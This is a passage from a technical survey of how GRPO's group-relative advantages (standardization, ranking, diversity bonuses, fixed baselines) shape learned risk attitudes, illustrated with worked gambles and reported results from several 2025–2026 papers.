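Prospect theory's diminishing sensitivity has a similar effect, though to a different degree, because it also makes the hundredth point count for less than the first. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve with a reference point of 0, a loss of 100 is worth −129.5 and a gain of 1 is worth 1. The gamble is therefore worth 0.9 − 12.95 = −12.0, and an agent following the curve refuses it. The long shot is worth 0.1 × 57.5 − 0.9 × 2.25 = +3.7, so the agent takes it. Training with small groups teaches the opposite choice in both cases. The theory's decision weights would widen the gap, because people tend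 to overweight rare outcomes.

Standardization does not introduce loss aversion. Reversing the signs of the payoffs reverses the signs of the advantages but leaves their sizes unchanged, which would not happen if losses weighed more than gains. *MDP-GRPO* therefore has to add that asymmetry, which it does by reshaping the group advantages and leaving the underlying rewards unchanged.

### Changing what else is in the group

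The division could still make the learned choice depend on the other responses. A test of this keeps the gamble and the safe option unchanged and adds a third option, a coin flip that pays +100 or −100. Average reward ranks the safe option above the gamble with or without the coin flip.

With groups of 8 and no coin flip, a policy that starts by choosing the gamble and the safe option equally often gives the gamble an average advantage of +0.49 and the safe option −0.49, and training ends with a policy that always gambles. If the coin flip is available and the policy starts by choosing all three options equally often, the gamble's average advantage falls to about −0.04 and the safe option's rises to about +0.02. The safe option's advantage stays higher as the policy gambles less often, so training eliminates the gamble.

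The coin flip changes the choice by making the divisor steadier. About 97% of groups contain at least one result of +100 or −100, up from 34%. The divisor is therefore usually large whether or not the gamble loses, so a one-point win no longer has much effect after division. The reversal also occurs when the safe option is itself a small gamble, with an even chance of +0.1 or −0.1, because the calculation hardly changes.

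This is reference dependence in the training rule, because the learned choice between the options reverses even though their payoffs stay the same. Kahneman and Tversky's human respondents changed their choice when the zero point shifted, whereas adding 100 to every payoff has no effect here. The other responses in the group affect the choice by setting the scale for payoff differences.

The long shot is a second example, with only two options. With groups of 64, the average update makes the long shot less likely if the policy picks it less than about 23% of the time, and more likely if the policy picks it more often than that. A policy that starts at 10% therefore learns to refuse it, while one that starts at 40% learns to take it every time. A poor baseline can also trap a policy on the wrong option through unlucky draws, but here the average update itself leads to different choices depending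 on where the policy starts.

### A driving planner that learned to collide more

In a real task, the same compression can hide the difference between a minor fault and a serious one. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to plan a car's path. They first trained it to predict human driving, then fine-tuned it using GRPO with groups of four. At each step, the reward was a weighted score between 0 and 1 for comfort, speed, progress and distance from danger, but it was set to 0 if the car collided with something or left the road.

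Suppose three paths in a group earn 1. If the fourth is merely uncomfortable, it loses the 0.2 that the reward assigns to comfort, and its standardized advantage is −1.73. If it collides, it loses the whole point, and its advantage is again −1.73. (The real calculation adds up advantages over the steps of a path, but it has the same weakness.)

Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation after the first stage of training, so most updates concerned comfort and other secondary goals. The squares of a group's standardized advantages always add up to G. A group whose rewards differ only because of comfort therefore has as much total weight as one with a crash. Tang and colleagues also prove that, under the reward statistics they measured, groups with violations have a larger spread, so dividing by the spread gives raw reward differences less weight in those groups.

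Their remedy, Variance-Decoupled GRPO, subtracts the group mean and divides by a fixed constant, 0.1 in the main runs. In the example, the uncomfortable path gets −1.5 and the colliding one −7.5. They tested the planners in simulated traffic, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Training | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 94.83 | 94.64 | 91.64 | 85.61 |
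| With GRPO | 93.87 | 96.93 | 94.11 | 88.65 |
| With the fixed divisor | 97.32 | 97.32 | 91.94 | 91.23 |

Standard GRPO raised the overall score but made collisions more common than before fine-tuning. The fixed divisor reduced collisions but lost most of the gain in progress. When the surrounding cars reacted to the planner, the fixed divisor also had a higher overall score (90.04 versus 88.35).

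A different step size is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because performance was stable for constants from 0.0001 to 0.1. But Tang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, and the collision score drops by only about one point under GRPO. The experiment also doesn't isolate the gamble effect, because the reward was bounded and much of the problem is the balance between scenarios, as with the weights on easy and hard mathematics problems. Still, it shows that the size of a loss can matter for safety even when no loss exceeds one point.

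Amplifying small differences helped the driving agent with language-based memory, but in Plan-R1 it shifted training toward small differences in comfort and away from avoiding crashes. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports that when the rewards for a prompt barely vary, dividing by their spread also magnifies the noise in that prompt's updates.

### Several rewards at once

Plan-R1 combined safety and comfort into one score before computing advantages. Many recipes likewise add up several rewards, and the group's spread then affects how much each one counts. *GDPO* shows how this loses information, using two responses that each receive two rewards of 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 give the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the responses differ on one reward in the first case and on both in the second. Standardizing each reward separately before adding them makes the difference in advantages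 twice as large in the second case.

On mathematics problems with a limit on answer length, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with separate standardization scored 29.4% on the AIME competition and produced fewer overlong answers than the same model trained with GRPO on the summed rewards, which scored 23.1%. Before this training, the model scored 29.8% but exceeded the limit on 91.5% of its answers, so separate standardization mostly preserved accuracy while shortening answers.

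Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, study what happens when the weights change during training. Their method gives each safety rule a weight that rises while the policy breaks the rule too often. If the trainer adds the weighted rewards first, the effective weight of each part becomes

(its chosen weight) × (its standard deviation in the group) / (standard deviation of the total)

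When the parts of a reward are added before standardizing, raising the weight on one rule also changes the divisor, and so changes the influence of every other part. In a driving test, the weight on staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the planner still missed its target. Standardizing each part separately raised compliance with that rule from 88.7% to 92.8% in real scenes, and the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774. In a simple grid world, adding first instead enforced the rules too strongly. Violations fell almost to zero although the chosen weights were small, because the effective weights were much larger.

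Even with separate standardization, a group in which every response obeys a rule provides no training signal about that rule. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, under idealized conditions, a reward's total influence in GDPO is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. If the comfort reward varies in 90% of groups and the collision reward in 5%, comfort has 18 times the influence at equal weights. The paper's method adjusts the weights for this difference in frequency.

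Standardizing each reward separately doesn't give safety priority either. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, points out that GDPO treats safety as one of five rewards. An attempt that scores 8 on its goal but violates a safety rule can therefore have a higher advantage than a safe attempt that scores 5.

### When the extreme reward is a mistake

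An extreme reward can also be a grading error, in which case training should discount it. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) measured how such errors affect the other responses in groups of 16. When it shifted rewards by four standard deviations, the group's divisor became 6.9 times too large, and only 14.5% of the contrast between the uncorrupted responses remained. The paper's method limits an outlier's contribution to both the divisor and the update, and keeps 52.9% of the contrast.

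Limiting the outlier's own contribution makes sense when a faulty grader produced it. In the −100 gamble, the outlier is a real loss, so limiting its contribution would remove evidence that the policy needs.

*MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. In a group of nine with one loss, four wins and four safe responses, the median is 0 and the median distance is 1, so the loss gets an advantage of −100 and each win gets +1. The loss keeps its full size because a single outlier hardly changes the divisor. But when more than half of a group's responses have the same reward, the median distance is zero, and only a small added constant prevents division by zero. With so few distinct payoffs, many groups would then produce enormous advantages, even for a win only one point above the median.

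## Ranking responses and rewarding them for standing out in the group

Standardization uses the group to turn each response's reward into an advantage, but the reward itself depends only on that response. Some trainers also make the reward depend on the group by rewarding a response for its rank, the share of other responses it beats, being the best in its group, or differing from the rest. Rewards based on rank or win rate can give training a reference point that moves with the policy's own results. With diversity bonuses, subtracting the group mean is no longer neutral, because a response can change the other responses' rewards, which are part of its baseline.

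### How prizes set the attitude to risk

If every response has a fixed quality, training on ranks still ends on the best response, because a better response has a better chance of a high rank whatever else is in the group. Ranking matters more when payoffs are uncertain.

Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group each pay a sure 0.5. The eighth can either do the same or pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 0.5 either way. In the table, tied responses share a prize or penalty equally, and a tie counts as half a win.

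| What the trainer scores | Safe response | Gamble | Favoured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 1 for the best | 1/8 | 1/2 | gamble |
| Penalty of 1 for the worst | −1/8 | −1/2 | safe |
| Share of rivals beaten | 1/2 | 1/2 | neither |

If the best response in a group of G wins a prize, the safe response's share of it is 1/G, so the prize favours the gamble in any group larger than two. In a group of two, being the best means beating the other response, so the prize is the same as a win rate.

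The incentive to gamble remains as more responses gamble. When the other seven responses all gamble, an eighth gamble still earns 1/8 of the prize on average, while a safe response wins only if all seven gambles lose, which has a probability of 1/128. Training therefore ends with a policy that always gambles, although each response earns 1/8 of the prize on average, the same as when every response was safe.

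A trainer can cancel this push by combining the two rules, with a prize of a for the best response and a penalty of b for the worst. The gamble then earns (a − b)/2 and the safe response (a − b)/8, so neither has an advantage when a equals b. In *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, Gilpatric (2009) studied contestants who choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. He found that a penalty for ranking last lets the organizer control risk-taking separately from effort. *Grind or Gamble?*, an experimental study of such contests, notes that his model has at least three contestants and assumes that taking more risk is costly.

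The win rate favours neither option here only because the gamble is symmetric. The lopsided gamble between +1 and −100 beats a safe 0 nine times out of ten, so training on win rates favours it despite its average loss of 9.1. Larger groups correct this mistake when it comes from dividing by the spread, but not when it comes from win rates, because a rank doesn't show how large a loss is.

### Contests, status and a moving reference point

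Economists have studied similar incentives in patent races and in animals' competition for mates. A common conjecture was that winner-take-all competition breeds risk-takers. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, tested it in a model where each player has a lottery and draws a payoff from it. The players compete in random groups, and the player with the highest payoff in each group produces all of its offspring, who inherit the winner's lottery. The share of the population with a given lottery corresponds to a policy's probability of choosing it. With only two lotteries, the share moves in the same direction as the probability would if a trainer rewarded only the best response.

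They found that the conjecture can fail in small groups. Three of their lotteries show why, and all three pay 1 on average:

| Lottery | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Sure thing | 1 for certain |
| Frequent winner | 1.5 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0 |
| Long shot | 2.5 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0.25 |

In groups of two, the sure thing beats the long shot two times out of three and takes over the population. The long shot does better in larger groups, because one high draw beats every rival at once. Under the model's rules, the sure thing wins in groups of three, the two lotteries coexist in groups of four, and the long shot takes over in groups of five or more. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups, the lottery with the better chance of very high payoffs always wins.

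Very large groups can also make real improvements hard to detect. Suppose one response scores 2 or 1 and another scores 2 or 0, each with equal probability. The first is never worse, but in a group of 64 some response almost always scores 2 and gets the reward for ranking first, so training hardly distinguishes between a 1 and a 0.

The three lotteries also form a cycle. In groups of two, the frequent winner beats the sure thing two times out of three, the sure thing beats the long shot equally often, and the long shot beats the frequent winner five times out of nine. A policy trained on win rates therefore has no best lottery, because training favours whichever lottery beats the one it chooses most often.

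Concern for rank can also change a person's attitude to risk at different levels of wealth. Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, used it to explain why people both gamble and buy insurance. In his model, people care about their wealth and about their place in the wealth distribution. An earlier version, Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, gives a simple case:

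V(w) = u(w) + γ · F(w)

Here w is a person's wealth, u is an ordinary concave utility, F(w) is the share of people who are poorer, and γ is the weight on status. A fair bet is attractive if winning would move the person ahead of many more people than losing would put them behind. This can happen below the most common level of wealth, where there are more people at each higher level.

A win rate is this formula without u. A response with reward r gets a score equal to the share of the policy's responses with rewards below r. If the policy's rewards cluster around one value, the win rate plotted against r is convex below that value and concave above it. Prospect theory's value curve has this shape too, with extra weight on losses. The win-rate curve changes from convex to concave where the policy's rewards are most common, so that point moves when those rewards change.

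This can reverse a learned choice. Suppose a policy starts with three equally common responses: a sure 0.5, an even chance of 1 or 0, and a third with a sure payoff. The gamble beats any sure payoff between 0 and 1 half the time, so its win rate is always 0.5, and training neither reinforces nor discourages it. If the third response pays 0.4, the sure 0.5 always beats it, and the policy learns to choose the sure 0.5. If the third response pays 0.6, the sure 0.5 always loses to it, so the policy learns to choose the 0.6, and the gamble becomes ever more likely relative to the sure 0.5.

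The original two options have the same payoffs in both cases, but the ranking rule favors a different one in each, so it is reference-dependent. Ranking by average reward would leave the two tied whatever reward the third response received. The reversal would still occur if the safe payoff rose from 0.5 to 0.51, so a policy can learn to rank the gamble above an option with a higher average. As with Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, the gamble becomes more attractive when the safe option counts as falling short.

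### Ranking in a language-model recipe

Trainers usually adopt ranks for practical reasons. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses are all right or all wrong, and reward models can produce scores on unstable scales. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with RLRR (Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards). A ranking model orders four responses at a time. The method then ranks the whole group of eight, placing correct answers above wrong ones and, among correct answers, much shorter ones above longer ones, and it uses the ranking model's output to decide the remaining order.

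In the pure version, the reward is (r_max − r)/(r_max − 1), where r is the response's rank (1 is best) and r_max is the rank of the worst response in the group. Without ties, this is the share of the other responses that the response outranks. Rewards in every group of eight without ties then have the same mean and spread, so dividing by the spread only rescales the update.

The hybrid version adds a small bonus for rank to the ordinary reward for correctness:

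reward = correctness + 0.1 · tanh(r_max / r − 1)

Because the tanh function levels off near 1, this bonus barely separates the top-ranked responses in a group of eight, although Niu and colleagues describe it as a significant boost for them. First place earns 0.1000, second place 0.0995, fifth place 0.054 and last place 0. Most of the incentive is to avoid the lower half, which slightly discourages risk-taking. If seven responses have the same quality and the eighth takes a gamble with even odds of finishing first or last, it earns an average bonus of 0.050. Matching the other seven would earn it an average of 0.059, with ties broken at random.

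On eight mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4% after GRPO, 55.4% with the hybrid reward and 55.5% with the pure reward. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9% after GRPO, 65.9% with the hybrid reward and 64.1% with the pure reward. With the larger model, the pure reward did no better than DAPO, which discards groups that are all right or all wrong and reached 64.2%.

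Little of the gain seems to come from judging quality. Niu and colleagues also tested a version that placed correct answers above wrong ones but randomized the order within each category. This version scored 37.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for GRPO and 38.0% for the full ranking model. It therefore achieved about 70% of the full model's improvement over GRPO. This may be partly because the method limits how far a correct answer's advantage can fall below zero, so a low random rank hardly discourages such an answer.

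The benefit also depends on group size. With groups of eight, RLRR scored one percentage point higher than GRPO on the mathematics benchmarks, but with groups of 16 both scored 55.4%. Larger groups more often contain both right and wrong answers, which GRPO needs in order to learn from a group.

For writing tasks, Niu and colleagues converted the scores of two existing reward models into ranks. This raised the overall result on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. With their own ranking model, the result was 81.3. Replacing scores with ranks gained less than two points, so most of the improvement to 81.3 comes from using a different judge.

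### Training for the best of several samples

Sometimes only the best response matters, as when a programmer generates eight solutions, runs the tests and keeps one that passes. In such cases, the trainer can maximize the expected score of the best of k samples. For right-or-wrong tasks, this is the chance that at least one sample is correct, known as pass@k.

This objective also favours gambles. The best of eight samples scores 0.5 if all take the sure 0.5, but 0.996 on average if all take the even chance of 1 or 0. Unlike a reward that raises one response's score by lowering the others', this is a real gain for a user who can pick out the best sample. A user who takes a single sample still gets 0.5 on average. With the gamble that pays +1 or −100, the best of eight samples is almost always +1, so training would favour always gambling, which would badly hurt a user who takes only one answer.

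On a right-or-wrong prompt with success rate p, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This rises with p, so the best policy on any one prompt is unchanged. But its slope is k(1 − p)^(k − 1), which puts far more weight on hard prompts. With k = 8, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets 89 times the weight of one at 50%, whereas dividing by the standard deviation in very large groups gives it only 2.3 times the weight.

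If the trainer rewards every response with the group's best score, GRPO learns nothing, because the rewards are equal and the advantages are all zero. A better method rewards each response by how much it raised the best score. If one response scores 1 and seven score 0.5, the first gets 0.5 and the others get 0. This method subtracts the best score among the other responses, which doesn't depend on the response being rewarded, so the subtraction is neutral again.

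The value of a response under this objective depends on the other samples because the outcome is the best score in the set. This isn't reference dependence in the psychological sense, since adding a different response can change the outcome itself. A second copy of a correct program adds nothing because it leaves the best score unchanged.

### When subtracting the group mean changes the objective

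A diversity bonus rewards a response for differing from the others in its group, so it also depends on the rest of the group. One motive for adding it is that ordinary rewards don't distinguish several different correct answers from one repeated. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that all correct responses in a GRPO group receive the same advantage, so the objective doesn't depend on how the policy spreads its probability among them. If a trainer adds a diversity bonus, however, GRPO may then remove much of it.

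Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derive exactly how much. Let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect for itself, and let ext(y) be the total reward that its groupmates can expect when y is in the group. For any reward that treats the groupmates alike, the average update is the policy gradient for an effective reward of

own(y) + α · ext(y)

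The weight α depends on the baseline:

| Update | Weight α on the groupmates' rewards |
|---|---|
| True gradient of the group's average reward | +1 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 0 |
| Group mean or leave-one-out baseline | −1/(G − 1) |

The proof starts from the leave-one-out baseline, which averages the groupmates' rewards, so its expected value once y is known is ext(y)/(G − 1). With ordinary rewards, this number is the same for every y and drops out of the update. With a group-dependent reward, it depends on y, so subtracting the baseline leaves −ext(y)/(G − 1) in the update. Using the group mean instead only rescales the leave-one-out advantage, so it has the same effect. But an update that aims to raise the group's average reward should count ext(y) positively, because y also affects the groupmates' rewards.

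GRPO rewards a response for lowering the rewards of the other responses in its group. Gao and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum tournament and compare it to natural selection in small populations, where an animal can gain by harming its rivals.

The effect is clearest in groups of two. Suppose two answers both have a quality of 0.8, and the reward is the quality multiplied by 1 + 2d, where d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical answers earn 0.8 each. In both cases, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero, with or without dividing by the spread, and GRPO can't learn from the difference in reward between the two cases.

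GRPO keeps part of the bonus in groups larger than two. When two answers differ, both earn the bonus, so its true weight is 1 + 1 = 2. In a group of G answers, GRPO gives it a weight of 1 − 1/(G − 1). It therefore keeps none of the bonus in groups of two, a third in groups of four, three sevenths in groups of eight, and always less than half.

Every win for one response is a loss for another, so the group's total win rate is constant and its true gradient is zero. GRPO instead multiplies the win-rate term by G/(G − 1). If win rate is the whole reward, this only rescales the update. If the win rates form a cycle, as they do with Dekel and Scotchmer's lotteries, the update doesn't increase any fixed objective.

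### The correction and its tests

Gao and colleagues' replacement, Team-GRPO, credits each response with G times the change it causes in the group's mean reward. It compares the group with and without that response, so the comparison value doesn't depend on the response. For rewards based on pairwise distances, this requires no extra model calls. Removing a response from a group of two leaves only one, so the method then uses an estimate based on the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

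Gao and colleagues ran a simple test comparing these formulas with the behaviour of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model. The model chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each response earned a bonus equal to the share of the other responses in its group that gave a different option. After 500 training steps, they read the probability of each option directly from the model's outputs.

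| Method | Group size | Predicted probabilities | Probabilities after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| GRPO without division | 4 | 0.875, 0.125, 0, 0 | 0.878, 0.122, 0, 0 |
| GRPO without division | 8 | 0.792, 0.208, 0, 0 | 0.797, 0.203, 0, 0 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 8 | 0.750, 0.250, 0, 0 | 0.751, 0.248, 0, 0 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 0.537, 0.287, 0.138, 0.037 | 0.541, 0.285, 0.136, 0.038 |

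In each of the 12 runs with an exact prediction, the absolute errors over the four options added up to at most 0.018. The qualities and the bonus were the same in every row, yet GRPO learned different policies with groups of two, four and eight. Team-GRPO's target doesn't depend on group size. The average reward, including the bonus, is 1.00 for the GRPO policy with groups of two and about 1.32 for the Team-GRPO policy.

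For this kind of bonus, the trainer can also fix GRPO by making the bonus larger. Tripling it in groups of four gave almost the same policy as Team-GRPO. No multiplier works in groups of two, because the bonus cancels completely. Scaling the bonus also can't restore the true gradient when the reward is quality times distance, as in the published diversity method DARLING.

A more realistic test used GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in many countries answered survey questions. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, so its answers should occur in the same proportions as that country's survey answers. The reward for a response was twice the share of people in the country who gave the same answer, minus the share of the other responses in the group that gave it. The table shows the squared error on 510 unseen questions after 200 training steps. The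 untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

In groups of two, the penalty for agreement is the same for both responses, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. Only the reward for popular answers remains, so GRPO learns to give the majority's answer. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples agreed. Dividing by the spread made no real difference, with an error of 0.508. A baseline from outside the group had an error of 0.131, so subtracting the group mean was much worse here than leaving it out.

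Larger groups reduced GRPO's bias but didn't remove it. If a country's answers split 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, the formula predicts that GRPO with groups of eight will give the first two answers 67.5% and 32.5% of the time and never give the others. Even with unlimited group size, the predicted policy exaggerates the majority.

Gao and colleagues also calculated results for six group-dependent rewards from recent methods, at group sizes of two, four and eight. GRPO never did better than a baseline from outside the group. When responses earned credit only for valid answers that no groupmate had given, GRPO reached 3% of Team-GRPO's result in groups of two. It matched Team-GRPO at every group size when one unit of reward was split among all correct responses. The tournament therefore does no harm when beating the groupmates and helping the group lead to the same policy.

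*Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the rivalry in another way. It gives each group a diversity score as a whole and subtracts the average score of other groups generated for the same task. Because a response can't affect the diversity of another group, this baseline is neutral.

### Which effect the designer wants

Whether GRPO's update counts as an error depends on the intended objective. Gao and colleagues provide unbiased methods for two objectives: crediting each response for its effect on the whole group, which requires α = 1, and crediting it only for its own reward with the groupmates held fixed, which requires α = 0. They argue that no designer would want a response to gain by lowering its groupmates' rewards. GRPO's weight is negative at every group size, so it fits neither objective.

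This argument is strong for diversity bonuses but applies differently to contests. With ranks and win rates, the group's total reward is fixed, so a response can raise its own reward only by lowering its rivals'. A designer who uses them must therefore want each response to be optimized for its own reward, and GRPO's updates push toward this. The problems with ranking come from the reward, which doesn't reflect the size of losses and depends on which rivals are present. Team-GRPO wouldn't solve them, because a constant total provides no learning signal.

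Gao and colleagues infer the aim of most of the diversity methods they examined from how developers evaluate them. The tests measure properties of a whole set of responses, such as how many valid answers it covers or whether at least one is correct, so the group's total reward is the natural target. The policy's parameters determine which responses appear in the group, so a response's effect on its groupmates' rewards belongs in the gradient even if the reward formula doesn't contain those parameters. The developers of GAPO, which penalizes answers that are common in the group, had argued that the usual update is unbiased because the formula doesn't contain them.

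The choice of aim also affects the quality of a single answer. On NoveltyBench, a test of variety in open-ended writing, Gao and colleagues trained with groups of two and a reward that multiplied quality by difference. GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model chose 23 in seven of ten samples. But the GRPO model's first answer to a prompt had an average quality score of 9.04, compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO and 7.58 for the untrained model.

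## Thresholds and unequal weights for above-average and below-average responses

When every response in a group fails, the least bad one still scores above the group mean, so GRPO gives it a positive advantage and makes it more likely. Some researchers see this as a flaw and have replaced the group mean with a fixed standard of correctness, or weighted responses below the mean differently from those above it. A fixed standard changes the average update very little. Unequal weights change it more, and when payoffs are noisy, they make the learned choice depend on the reference point.

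### A floor under the group mean

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, give an example from training a model to judge other models' answers. The model reads a question and two answers, one right and one wrong, and rates each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward is 1 or 0.5 if it rates the right answer higher, −1 if it is mildly mistaken and −2 if it is badly mistaken. In the example, it rated a correct program −1 and an incorrect one 1, and got a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so this wrong verdict got an advantage of +0.125. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

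Their method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), puts a floor under the baseline:

baseline = max(threshold, group mean)

With a threshold of 0, the wrong verdict in the example gets −1. Once the group mean rises above 0, the baseline is the group mean again, so a confident right verdict still scores higher than a hesitant one.

Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge either programs, in groups of 8, or mathematics answers, in groups of 16. They then tested each model on both subjects. The table shows accuracy averaged over 16 samples per question.

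| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Programs | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Programs | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Programs | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other, and Garg and colleagues conclude that it learns reasoning that transfers better. But the differences are small, and the tests had only 157 mathematics questions and 196 programming questions. When they counted a question as solved if any of the 16 samples was right, CoRPO led on mathematics by 90.1% to 88.8%, a difference of two questions. In Hou's experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed scored up to 1.8 points apart, which is more than any gap in the table.

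### What the floor changes on average

Giving a failure a positive advantage is less harmful than it sounds. Suppose a policy gives a right answer (reward 1) 10% of the time, a mild failure (−1) 40% of the time and a severe failure (−2) 50% of the time. Its average reward is −1.3, so the mild failure's advantage is −1 + 1.3 = +0.3, and the average push on its logit is 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.12.

With a fixed baseline of 0, every draw of the mild failure lowers its logit, but the average update to that logit is still +0.12. This is because draws of the severe failure, which have an advantage of −2, lower that response's logit and raise the others. The mild failure therefore becomes more likely under either baseline, as the neutrality proof for baselines implies. It starts to become less likely once the policy's average reward exceeds −1.

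CoRPO's baseline switches between the threshold and the group mean, and a response's own reward helps determine which applies. In a group of eight, an extra point of reward raises a response's advantage by a full point when the baseline is the threshold, but by only 7/8 of a point when it is the group mean.

Rewards above the threshold can therefore count for slightly less than rewards below it. Suppose seven responses earn exactly the threshold, and the eighth takes an even gamble on one point more or one point less. Winning gives it an advantage of +0.875 and losing gives it −1, for an average of −0.0625, while a safe response would get 0. The penalty disappears if the threshold is far above or far below both outcomes. CoRPO therefore does create a reference point, but in a group of eight, losses weigh at most 8/7 as much as gains, and larger groups bring the ratio closer to 1.

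Any larger effect has to come from the limited number of samples in each update. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, work out what happens to responses that the policy did not draw. For a policy with one logit per response, the logit of an undrawn response changes by

−(sum of the group's advantages) × (the response's probability)

up to the step size. Mean-centred advantages add up to zero, so the undrawn responses' logits stay where they are. In a group of failures, CoRPO's advantages have a negative sum. The update then pushes down everything the policy drew and raises everything else in proportion to its current probability, whether right or wrong. This keeps the policy exploring, as high baselines did in the bandit experiments. Early in training, positive advantages contributed only about 0.3 times as much to CoRPO's loss as negative ones, while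 the two contributed equally under GRPO.

Reusing a batch for several updates would also stop the baseline from cancelling, but Garg and colleagues made only one update per batch.

They did discard groups in which all rewards were equal. This doesn't affect mean-centred advantages, which are zero in such groups anyway, but it matters with a fixed threshold. Suppose a policy fails every time, with a severe failure (−2) 95% of the time and a mild one (−1) 5% of the time. In groups of eight, a mild failure almost always lands in a mixed group, so its average advantage is about −1. A severe failure lands in a mixed group only 30% of the time, so its average advantage is −2 × 0.30 = −0.6. Training would then make the mild failure even rarer, although it has the higher reward. In this example, the reversal occurs whenever mild failures make up less than about 9% of responses. Right answers would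 still have positive advantages, so the problem affects only the ranking of failures. Still, a fixed baseline is neutral only if the trainer keeps the groups with equal rewards.

### Two tests of a fixed baseline

Two experiments replaced the group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5 and had conflicting results. Both gave a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones.

In Niu and colleagues' experiments, the fixed baseline caused a significant drop in GRPO's performance. The share of responses cut off by the length limit became unstable, and accuracy declined late in training. Their ranking method also did worse with a fixed baseline of 1. They had already addressed the complaint about failures with a milder change, keeping the group mean and capping the advantage of a wrong answer at +0.001.

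Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, report large gains instead. Their "Sign" advantage is 2r − 1, so a right answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. This equals a baseline of 0.5 with the advantages doubled. They trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school problems for 200 steps. The rival method subtracted the group mean and divided by the group's spread. (They call it DrGRPO, although the original Dr. GRPO leaves out that division.)

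| Group size | Group mean | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% (7 runs) | 73.8% (7 runs) |
| 8 | 81.7% (7 runs) | 85.8% (5 runs) |

The untrained model scored 25.5%, so the group-mean method learned almost nothing with groups of four. Nie and colleagues attribute this to groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, which gave the method no signal and made up 69% of the groups they logged in one run. They prove that the penalties from all-wrong groups raise pass@G, the chance that at least one of G answers is right.

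The whole rule increases average accuracy, as any neutral baseline would, rather than maximizing pass@G. The other groups contribute too, which brings the total average update to exactly 2∇p, where p is the prompt's success rate. The group-mean method also doesn't lose 69% of its average update to unanimous groups, because the mixed groups make up for them. For example, if one answer in four is right, its mean-centred advantage is 0.75, whereas a fixed baseline of 0.5 would give it 0.5. At a success rate of 25%, Nie and colleagues calculate an average update of 1.425∇p for the group-mean method with division.

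The size of the average update cannot explain most of the gap, because another fixed-threshold rule that Nie and colleagues tested still reached 45.9% with an average update of only 1.016∇p at that success rate. A fixed baseline can penalize a fault that all four responses share, while the group-mean method can penalize it only in a group where some response avoids it.

That fault may have had little to do with mathematics. In a separate test on 200 problems of the same kind, with sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model got 81.4% right. It could therefore already solve most of them, and the 25.5% probably reflects answers that were unfinished or in the wrong format. The training runs with groups of four limited responses to 256 tokens. In the separate test, the Sign model scored 93.2% and the group-mean model 85.3%, a lead of 8 points instead of 45.

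Results on harder problems were also less favourable to Sign. On the MATH-500 test, three Sign models trained with groups of eight had a lower average score than three group-mean models and varied far more. The Sign models scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, while the group-mean models all scored between 32.0% and 32.8%.

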